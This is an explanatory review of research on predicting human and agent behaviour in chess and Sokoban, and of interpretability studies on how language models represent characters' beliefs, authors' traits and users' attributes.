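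McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that exploring just ten lines lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and concluded that a predictor of human moves should not use search. But in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) explored 50 lines with the same Maia networks and varied $c$. A lower $c$ gives less weight to what people tend to play. For the network for 1900-rated players, search with $c = 2$ raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3%, while $c = 0.5$ lowered it to 52.4%. For 1100-rated players, the best setting raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and $c = 0.5$ lowered it by nearly four.

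Search could improve predictions if it stayed close to human habits, and it helped more with stronger players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so modelling their planning helps more.

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network, Allie, to predict which move a person would play and how long they would think about it. They then had Allie search longer in positions where it expected a person to think longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie played at a level of 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Search raised its accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, with the benefit coming at ratings of 2300 and above.

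A version of Allie that explored 50 lines in every position also matched 55.9% of moves. If the search followed people's reasoning, we might expect it to predict their moves better when its length varied with their thinking time. Varying the length made Allie play better against strong opponents, so a program can reach a person's level of play without getting much better at predicting that person's moves.

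Search made predictions much worse in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026), which adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. The adapted model matched 45.5% of the players' moves on average, but only 26.3% when the researchers added a search of 100 lines. Search did bring the model closer to the players on a measure of style that compares the overall mix of moves, but a model can score well on this measure by making typical moves at the wrong times. The researchers also warn that search may have improved the score partly by smoothing out the mix. The fall in accuracy is better evidence about whether search helps to predict a particular choice.

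Engine evaluations improve predictions most clearly for the strongest players. In *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), Maia-3 listed its 16 most likely moves and Stockfish evaluated each one. A small second network then learned to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using these evaluations. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised move-prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% below a rating of 2800 and by far more above it, as measured by a score that penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the move actually played. Carlson had not supplied engine evaluations for most of the games below 2800, so this isn't a fair test of whether calculation only starts to matter at that level.

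A better comparison used two networks trained on the same games between players rated above 2800, but only one network received the evaluations. The evaluations improved the score by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. Carlson found a similar difference in the board game Go, where search improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2% and made almost no difference for amateurs.

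Carlson argues that the search supplies a stage of expert thinking that Maia-3 lacks, the careful checking of a few candidate moves. The gain was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided that move. But the second network receives only a few facts about each move, such as its score and rank, and not the lines of play that the engine examined. And when Carlson replaced Stockfish with Leela, which searches in a very different way, the gains were almost the same up to a rating of 3000. The predictor seems to benefit from the information that a move fails, whichever calculation reveals it. Very strong players usually discover this too, but the predictor can use the result without reproducing their reasoning.

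### Predicting the mistakes of hurried players

The Maia studies left out moves made under time pressure. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two similar networks on games that included such moves, and gave only one of them information about the clock. That network was just 0.73 percentage points more accurate over all positions. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, it correctly predicted 59.1% of their moves, compared with 56.6% for the other network.

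The network with the clock also blundered about as often as people did. In a set of these positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time. Moves drawn from that network's predictions were blunders 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the network without the clock. The researchers then kept the boards the same but changed the first network's inputs to show that the players had plenty of time and had been moving at a comfortable pace. Its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. This is good evidence that the network was using the clock, and not just differences in how the board looks when players are in time trouble.

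A player who is short of time calculates less and so makes more mistakes. The network can predict this effect even though it passes every position through the same eight layers, however much time the player has. This is easier to explain if the network has learned which mistakes hurried players tend to make than if it has to reproduce their reasoning.

### Learning an engine's judgements without its search

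Researchers know exactly how a chess engine reaches its decisions. Stockfish examines many possible continuations before it evaluates a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations directly from the position, using 15 billion evaluations from 10 million games. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess without a search program.

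Much of what Stockfish finds by searching can thus be predicted without running its search. "Amortized" in the title means that most of the computation happens once, during training, instead of being repeated for every move. However, Ruoss and colleagues say that perfect imitation of Stockfish is still beyond reach. A network may also look ahead within its own layers, as Leela's does, so strong play without external search doesn't show that it evaluates positions by pattern recognition alone.

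### Reading an agent's plan or running the agent

Researchers can also predict what an artificial agent will do by running a copy of it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared this method with predicting from the agent's internal state. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

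Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly. Before they act, they try out sequences of actions in a learned world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond. A third, DRC, has no world model or planning program, but it behaves as if it plans. For example, it does better when it has more time to compute. The fourth, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning.

The researchers trained a separate network for each agent to predict that agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network was right 40% of the time when it received only the current state of the puzzle and the agent's current action, and 87% of the time when it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans improved predictions by a similar amount. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.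 They may contain plans in a form that is harder to read, or they may simply describe the puzzle in a more convenient form.

The researchers then ran copies of DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned world model and gave the results to the predictor. Its predictions were even better than those based on the explicit planners' plans. The world model was nearly perfect, so the copies did almost exactly what the real agents went on to do.

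Chung and colleagues did not compare simulation with plan-reading on the same agent. They never simulated MuZero or Thinker, partly because a copy of either agent would have had to plan again at every simulated step, which requires a world model that stays accurate for longer. The study shows that plans are the more useful internal state to read, and that simulation works well for agents without readable plans. It does not show which method would work better for MuZero.

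Chung and colleagues tested the effect of a poor world model by making the model smaller, making the environment partly random, or displaying the agent's position inaccurately. Action predictions based on the explicit planners' plans generally suffered less than those based on simulation. Chung and colleagues suggest that a plan can remain informative even if it gets details of the future wrong, whereas a simulated agent may enter situations it never met in training and behave in ways the real agent would not.

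The researchers also tried to predict whether an agent would step on a marked square. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the square did not affect the agents' reward, so training did not favor representing it. Simulation with a good world model predicted this very well, since the simulated copy's path showed whether it crossed the square. With poor world models, neither method was consistently better.

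### Predicting people's choices in experiments

A predictor of human choices has to learn from behaviour, because nobody can run a copy of a person. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments. They call the result a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a single model that covers many tasks.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects this description, arguing that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition" because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. According to the paper, Centaur would probably do well on any data with some statistical regularity, even data that did not come from people. If so, its success in predicting human choices would be weak evidence of how people think.

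This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it is weaker as a claim about what happens inside the network. Although Binz and colleagues did not design Centaur around a mechanism of human thought, training could still have produced something similar to one, and only examining the network's activations could show whether it did.

Critics have also objected that Centaur relies on shortcuts. In many experiments people make a long series of similar choices, so a model could predict the next choice well by continuing the pattern of earlier ones, using little information about the task. One way to test this is to rewrite the instructions so that they call for a different choice, much as Ullman changed his stories so that Sam could see into the bag. If the model's predictions stay the same, it isn't using the instructions the way a person would.

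### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even an ideal predictor that learns only from behaviour cannot always determine the reason for a choice. Ana, the careful chess player from the first section, might decline every free pawn because she distrusts free pawns, or because she calculates each time and finds a trap. If every free pawn in her past games was a trap, both explanations fit her record equally well. They lead to different predictions only when an opponent leaves a pawn by mistake.

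Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and ask what an observer can infer about the agent's beliefs from that behaviour. They then derive bounds on how the agent might behave in an environment where nobody has observed it. These are theoretical limits on prediction from behavioural data alone, so a better network trained on the same data could not overcome them. Access to the agent's internal state might help overcome them, as MuZero's plans suggest.

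Most of the successful predictors in these experiments had no built-in simulation of their subject. Maia-3 predicts ordinary players better than earlier systems that search, and Dziwniel and Lu's network, which uses a fixed amount of computation, reproduces the blunder rate of hurried players. Running the agent itself worked best when the researchers had an exact copy of it and an accurate model of its surroundings, which they never have for a person. Search helped most in predicting the strongest human players, whose choices often depend on a tactical detail that the predictor would otherwise miss. Even then, an engine that calculates very differently from a person could supply that detail.

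## How language models store and use the beliefs of characters

Answers to false-belief tests often can't show whether a language model keeps a record of what each character believes, separate from what is true in the story. Since 2024, several groups have looked for such a record in the activations of models with public weights.

### Probes for the character's view and the reader's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories from BigToM, a set of theory-of-mind tests. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers ended each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true in the story (the reader's view) and whether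 Noor believed it (the character's view). The two answers differ when Noor doesn't see the swap.

The probes read the attention heads of Mistral-7B at the last token. An attention module has several heads, which work in parallel and can each bring in different information from earlier tokens.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy at the best head | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true in the story | 97.8% | 50% |
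| Whether the character believes it | 78.3% | 50% |
| Both at once | 79.0% | 25% |

Many heads carried the reader's view. Most were no better than chance on the character's view, and the exceptions were in the middle layers.

The linear probe's 78.3% accuracy suggests that the model had probably done part of the work of inferring Noor's belief. If a head carried only two facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, a linear probe could not work out her belief by adding them up, because she believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't. Zhu and colleagues also tried more flexible probes, which were more accurate overall, but a flexible probe can combine the two facts on its own.

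The researchers then steered the model while it answered questions about what the character believed. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed those heads' outputs in various directions.

| | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Steered towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
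| Steered away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Steered towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Steered towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Without steering, Mistral usually got the character's belief wrong when the character had missed the change. Steering towards the character's belief alone made almost no difference, even though a probe could read that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for what is true may have masked the signal for the character's belief.

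Steering along the direction that combined both views nearly doubled the number of stories for which Mistral got both versions right. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and the last column barely changed. Steering may have only made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, but that can't fully explain Mistral's improvement.

The combined direction also improved Mistral's answers to questions that weren't used to find it. Mistral's score rose from 30% to 40% on questions about what a mistaken character would do next, and from 63.8% to 71.0% on false-belief questions from a test with differently written stories. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. The direction therefore influences Mistral's answers about beliefs fairly generally, but these results don't explain how the model works out what Noor believes.

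### How the lookback mechanism works

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how three language models, mainly Llama-3-70B, track what characters believe. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains, because she did not see Bob fill it.

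While the model processes the story, it has no information about which question will follow. According to Prakash and colleagues, it therefore leaves each drink where it is in the text, attaches some marks to it, and retrieves it once the question has come. The marks record order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, whatever their names are. For the question about Carla and the cup, the mechanism has four steps:

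1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" carry the marks "second character" and "second object".
2. Attention copies both marks to the token "coffee", where they sit next to a third mark, "second drink". By layers 33 to 38, this one activation ties Carla, the cup and the coffee together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so attention also brings copies of their two marks to the last token of the prompt, by about layer 34. A head at that token finds the drink with matching marks and retrieves "second drink".
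4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token carries the mark "second drink" but not the word. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the mark to find the token "coffee" and retrieves the word itself, which the model outputs.

Prakash and colleagues borrow their terms from computer memory. The copy of a mark at the end of the prompt is a pointer, the copy at the drink is an address, and the information stored beside the address is the payload. They call the whole process a lookback.

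Ordinary attention is enough to match a pointer to an address. The weight that a head at position $t$ gives to an earlier position $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad q_t = W_Q h_t, \quad k_s = W_K h_s$$

where $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the activations at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors $q_t$ and $k_s$. The pointer is part of $h_t$ and the address is part of $h_s$. If training has shaped the matrices so that matching marks give a large product, the head copies mainly from the position with the right address. A third matrix determines what it copies, which is the payload.

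### The patching experiments behind the account

The best evidence concerns the last step. The researchers ran a second prompt in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were different, so the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the last token from this run into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation held the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The lookback account predicts this because at that stage the copied activation carries only the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

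Another experiment tested whether the model keeps two copies of each mark. The researchers replaced the activations at the characters and objects with ones that carried the opposite marks. When they let the rest of the network recompute, the answer stayed the same, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink.

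Some prompts add that Bob can see what Carla does, so the model should answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues found evidence that the model uses a third lookback for these prompts, starting from a mark at the sentence about who can see whom. They could make the model treat an unobserved action as observed by replacing the activations at that sentence in layers 10 to 23, or those at the question after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but making both together did, as one would expect if two copies of a mark have to match. It is less certain what the model retrieves in this step, but blocking attention between sentences suggests that it is the mark for the observed character, which would let the model find Carla's drink when asked about Bob.

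The experiments explain in unusual detail how the model answers these questions, but the questions are easy. The prompt includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the model doesn't have to supply that rule itself. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it, and no character holds a false belief.

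The researchers repeated some of the experiments on stories from BigToM, whose characters can be mistaken. They found pointers and payloads in similar layers of Llama-3-70B, but the directions encoding them largely differed from those in the restaurant stories. They describe this evidence as preliminary because BigToM's stories did not allow all of the experiments.

### One slot for the value, with separate routing

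In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality, typically of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers studied versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

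Steele and colleagues first searched for a subspace of the activation, with only a few dimensions, that controls which colour the model names. Copying this subspace from a prompt with a different colour changes the answer to that colour. A subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief was 87% to 95% as effective at changing answers about the real cup, depending on the model. It should have had little effect on those answers if the model stored beliefs and facts separately. They call the subspace a value slot. It holds a colour, but not whether the colour is what Anna believes or what is true.

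They found the separation at the last token of the question instead. The researchers trained a second subspace and copied its contents from another prompt, such as one mentioning that Tom believes a ball is green, into the end of the question about the cup. The model normally completes "The cup is" with "red", the true colour. After the copying, it answered "blue", Anna's belief, in every case. It never named the ball's colour, so the copying transferred an instruction to report a belief but not the belief itself.

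A corresponding subspace from prompts about reality had the opposite effect. Steele and colleagues call the two subspaces routers. The routers are largely separate, since using the wrong one produced at most 28% of the right one's effect, and almost none in Mistral and OLMo-2.

A search for effective transplants can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. To check whether the network normally uses the routers, the researchers deleted each one during runs with no transplant. In OLMo-2, deleting the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and deleting the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Deleting the wrong router or a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

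In one of the Qwen models, a linear probe on the activations at the colour words classified perfectly whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the subspace that controlled the colour did not select between the two, so a probe alone would have been misleading.

### Whether the router fits the lookback account

The belief in these prompts is stated outright. In other prompts, the model has to infer it. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. In the models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled these inferred beliefs, at 74% to 97% of its strength on stated ones. Steele and colleagues conclude that both kinds of belief end up in the same slot, and that a lookback puts the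 inferred ones there. However, they tested for this lookback only by changing the text and did not trace it inside the network.

In both accounts, the transplant determined which value the model selected from its own prompt but did not supply the value itself. When Prakash and colleagues transplanted a pointer, the model output the other drink from its own story. When Steele and colleagues transplanted a router, the model output the other colour from its own prompt.

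The router can't simply be the mark "first drink" or "second drink", because Steele and colleagues randomized the order of the belief and the fact in the prompt, and the router selected the right colour whichever came first. It probably acts earlier, at the stage where the lookback account places the marks for the queried character and object. Steele and colleagues also suggest that the router may be close to this part of the lookback. Testing this would require intervening on the vectors $q_t$ and $k_s$ that attention compares, which they have not done.

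The findings complement each other. The lookback account explains how a model finds a value that belongs to a particular character, and the router explains how the model can choose between that value and a conflicting fact. But nobody has yet shown both mechanisms in the same model on the same story.

### Belief heads and when they form

Both of these studies examined finished models. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) also studied how such mechanisms develop during training. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that designs, runs and checks its own experiments on other models. One of its projects concerned Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers published copies saved during training.

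In these experiments, the model learned the conflicting fact in training rather than from the prompt. For example, the prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model has to complete a sentence about either where James thinks the final is (Los Angeles) or where it really is (New Jersey). The model is scored as correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternative, so guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues call the second kind of question "personal belief", although the correct answer is the fact and not what the character believes.

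The system ranked attention heads by how much their parameters mattered for each kind of question, then masked the top ones by setting their output to zero. In Pythia-1B, masking a single head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the fact stayed at 71%. Masking three other heads lowered accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Neither change much affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, and masking random heads had little effect.

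Without the three heads, the model nearly always named the place in the prompt, whichever question it was asked. Without the head in layer 4, it usually gave the fact, even when the question was about James. The three heads therefore seem to push the answer towards what the model learned in training, and the layer 4 head towards what the prompt states.

This also suggests a simpler explanation for the head in layer 4, which the results from Pythia do not rule out. Los Angeles is the only candidate the prompt mentions, so the model can answer correctly by copying it, without representing it as something James believes. When Steele and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes, it scored 94% when the prompt mentioned only one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

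The order of development fits this explanation too. Pythia-1B was already good at reporting James's belief after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, while its ability to give the fact despite his belief developed later and more gradually. Masking each group of heads had a larger effect as the ability that group supports improved. Copying from the prompt may be easier to learn than overriding the prompt with a remembered fact.

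Mechanist found similar heads in two OLMo models. In the larger models, a single head still mattered most for reporting beliefs, but it took the top 25 heads together to account for factual answers in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. The smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) reported beliefs poorly and had no clearly identifiable belief heads.

Wang and colleagues also report that amplifying the heads can improve accuracy. A small probe classified each question, and the system then amplified the corresponding heads. On facts not used to find the heads or train the probe, this raised overall accuracy in Pythia-1B by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for a hint in the prompt about which kind of answer to give. In Pythia-2.8B, amplifying the heads raised accuracy by only 3.5 points.

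### Wording, longer stories and larger models

Language models represent characters' beliefs less stably than they represent the facts of a story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues probed several families of models. The probes could read what was true in the story fairly reliably whatever the prompt, but the representations of what others believed changed with the prompt's wording, even when the change should not have mattered. These belief representations were more accurate in larger models and after instruction tuning.

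Some of the later findings are more robust. In one Qwen model, a router trained on prompts with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", but this is a narrow test because the new prompts had the same simple structure. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered both kinds of question accurately enough for the main experiments on only one of five prompt samples. Even so, the slot worked similarly on all five. The 14-billion-parameter model was accurate enough on every sample.

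Longer stories are a problem even for larger models. Prakash and colleagues added a third character, object and drink to their stories and tested three models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. All three could still answer when no character saw another's actions, and patching showed the same mechanism in the one model they examined. None could reliably answer when some characters could see others.

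Outside researchers can't examine the strongest commercial models in this way. These models can follow much more complicated stories, and they often write out their reasoning before answering. They may use lookbacks as one step among many, or they may use a different mechanism.

It is also unclear whether models use these representations when nobody asks about a belief. The models in Ackerman's game often failed to act on beliefs they could state. A model might represent a belief without using it to choose an action, or it might work out the belief only when a question requires it. van Duijn and colleagues propose changing a model's representation of its partner's beliefs while it plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, where players must reason about what others know. They know of no experiment that has done this.

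### Keeping track of beliefs and simulating a mind

The lookback mechanism meets the definition of an agent model, at least for short stories. The network represents what a character knows, and changing that representation changes the network's prediction of what the character believes. But it represents only a few facts about the character and no lasting traits such as caution or honesty.

Simulation also requires steps that correspond to the character's own deliberation. Carla remembers pouring the coffee. She doesn't work out that she is the second character and then search for the second drink. The steps that Prakash and colleagues found correspond to those of a reader looking something up in the story. The same steps could answer a question about what Carla poured, which involves no belief. Earlier studies found similar order marks in tasks where a model only has to track which object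 has which property.

The ordinary program that You and colleagues used for nested beliefs kept track of them without reproducing anyone's thinking. A network that does the same with marks and pointers is not simulating a mind either.

The model's steps resemble Bob's own thinking, but in a story this short the resemblance is weak evidence that the model simulates him. Bob sees Carla pour coffee into the cup and concludes that it contains coffee. The model likewise moves from Bob's view of Carla to Carla's drink, so it may be simulating the only mental step Bob takes. But a table of who saw what would give the same answer as a simulation of Bob, in about the same number of steps.

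van Duijn and colleagues doubt that the philosophers' distinction between simulation and implicit theory applies neatly to language models. Simulation as philosophers usually describe it draws on a body and an emotional life of one's own, which makes it hard to say what the equivalent would be. They do see a parallel in the way language models write from a character's point of view.

None of these studies tested characters whose beliefs depend on a chain of reasoning, which would be a better test. Suppose Bob finds the cup empty, notices a coffee stain on Carla's sleeve, and wrongly concludes that she drank the coffee. A network that simulated Bob would represent the intermediate conclusions that led him to this belief. Changing one of those conclusions in the network, for instance so that Bob takes the stain for paint, should change his later conclusions and, through them, the network's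 prediction of what he says to Carla.

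## Author, user and persona attributes in language-model activations

A story may state what its characters know and want, but it rarely describes its author, so readers infer the author's opinions and abilities from the text. Inferring these traits could also help a language model predict the rest of a document, because the same person usually wrote all of it.

### Why predicting text rewards inferring the author

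Andreas treats text as the product of many agents. Each has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes text to carry it out. He argues that a language model can infer some of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions from the text so far, and that these inferences influence its predictions, much as a real author's intentions influence their writing. He admits this is a simplification, since people sometimes write without a particular intention and programs produce some online text.

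The argument can be put in terms of probability. If $c$ is the text so far and $x$ is the next word, an ideal predictor's distribution is a mixture over the possible authors $a$:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(x \mid a, c), \qquad p(a \mid c) \propto p(a)\, p(c \mid a)$$

The weight on each author, $p(a \mid c)$, depends on how common that author's texts are and how likely that author is to write $c$.

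Suppose that a website's restaurant reviews come from two people in equal numbers. Mia complains about cold soup in 40% of her reviews and about a rude waiter in 50%. Ben makes each complaint in 10% of his. For either of them, making one complaint doesn't make the other more likely. If a new review begins with cold soup, the probability that Mia wrote it rises from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.8$$

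The probability that the review will mention a rude waiter is now $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$, up from 0.30 before the review mentioned the soup. A network that kept predicting 0.30 would do worse in training. If the review then mentions a rude waiter, the probability that Mia wrote it rises to about 0.95.

The network could arrive at 42% without representing Mia, by learning that cold soup and rude waiters tend to appear together. But a long review has dozens of details, which soon form too many combinations to learn one by one. It is simpler to keep a running estimate of who the author is. Cold soup multiplies the odds in favour of Mia by 4 and a rude waiter multiplies them by 5, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 20:1. On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications become additions. A transformer's layers add to the residual stream, so a single direction there could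 hold the running total.

However, the same total also measures how negative the review is. If Mia and Ben differ only in how much they complain, a representation of the author would lead to the same predictions as a representation of the tone.

Andreas discusses an LSTM that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether a review was positive, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether ratings were good or bad. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. The neuron could represent the reviewer's opinion of the product or only the review's tone.

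A language model also has no fixed author when it starts a new document. Each word it outputs becomes evidence about who is writing the rest. When Andreas sampled freely from his toy network, 31% of the documents fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the type who believes everything.

### Player skill in a chess-transcript model

Chess is a clearer case because a player's strength can be measured independently. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on the text of 16 million Lichess games, without ratings. The networks learned only to predict the next character, but they played legal moves more than 99% of the time.

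Karvonen then trained linear probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the 16-layer network was right 90.5% of the time. The best probe on an untrained network of the same design reached 69.3%, so a probe can pick up some clues to skill from the games even when the network has learned nothing. Training the network accounted for the other 21 percentage points.

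To steer the networks, he averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players. He then added or subtracted the resulting skill vector as the networks played. The opponent was Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves.

| | Win rate without steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
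|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The steered networks still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, so the vector did not simply disrupt their play. In the games with a random start, the network faced positions that only weak players would normally reach, and the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the network therefore predicts the moves of weak players, although it can make better ones. We would expect this from the mixture formula. Adding the skill vector shifts the weight back towards strong players and recovers much of the lost strength.

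The vector may still represent a feature of the game, such as how orderly it looks, rather than a player's skill. Chess websites also tend to pair players of similar strength, so the probe doesn't show whether the network keeps a separate estimate for each player. The evidence for player modelling would be stronger if the network could represent a strong player facing a weak one and predict good moves for the first and blunders for the second.

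### What chat models infer about their users

A chat model mostly predicts the words of one speaker, the assistant, but a good reply often depends on who is asking. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the user in Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then appended the start of a chatbot message to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of that message.

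They also trained a second set of probes, called control probes, on the last token of the user's message. They then used the directions from both sets to steer the model's replies to 30 questions per attribute. They gave GPT-4 pairs of replies steered towards contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and asked it to match each reply to its intended user. Guessing would be right half the time.

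| Attribute | Accuracy of the reading probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

Steering changed the content of replies as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

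Garg (2026) concludes in *How High Is 0.6?* that the probes' accuracies neither show nor rule out that the model represents its users. The paper proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the accuracy that simple features of the input can reach without the model's activations. For these conversations, a classifier that only counted short sequences in the text reached 92% to 98%, and all the reading probes fell within its margin of error. The characters in the conversations had been written to reveal their attributes, so almost any method would have detected those attributes. The higher accuracy in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just reading the raw text, might only mean that those layers make the same clues easier to read.

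Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the probes became more accurate as the conversations went on, and that their mistakes matched the model's behaviour. For example, the model kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the dashboard showed him as a woman.

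His case shows that a model's representation of a user can be wrong and still shape its replies. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore try to recover what the model believes about the user, whether or not it is true. After each conversation they ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including education, political orientation and emotional state. A second copy of the model gets the same questions but not the conversation. A matrix $A$ compresses an activation $h'$ from the first copy into 128 numbers, and a matrix $B$ writes these into the second copy's activation $h$:

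$$\tilde h = h + B A h'$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to make the second copy give the same answers as the first. Any information about the user that the second copy needs must pass through the 128 numbers. The researchers used about 58,000 texts, including real conversations and adversarial prompts, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They then steered within this compressed space, for example from "male" to "female". In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed answers in 78% of trials. Steering the full activation by the same amount changed 21%, and adding a random vector changed 13%. The method also beat both alternatives in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, although random vectors changed 27% of answers in Qwen.

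In Llama, changing one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 an average of 37% of the time. Some of this may be reasonable, since someone's education is evidence about their income. But the directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical). These are different traits, and a hostile person can trust AI. The models seem to have combined them into a general representation of how difficult the user is, and changing this representation also affected how often the model declined requests.

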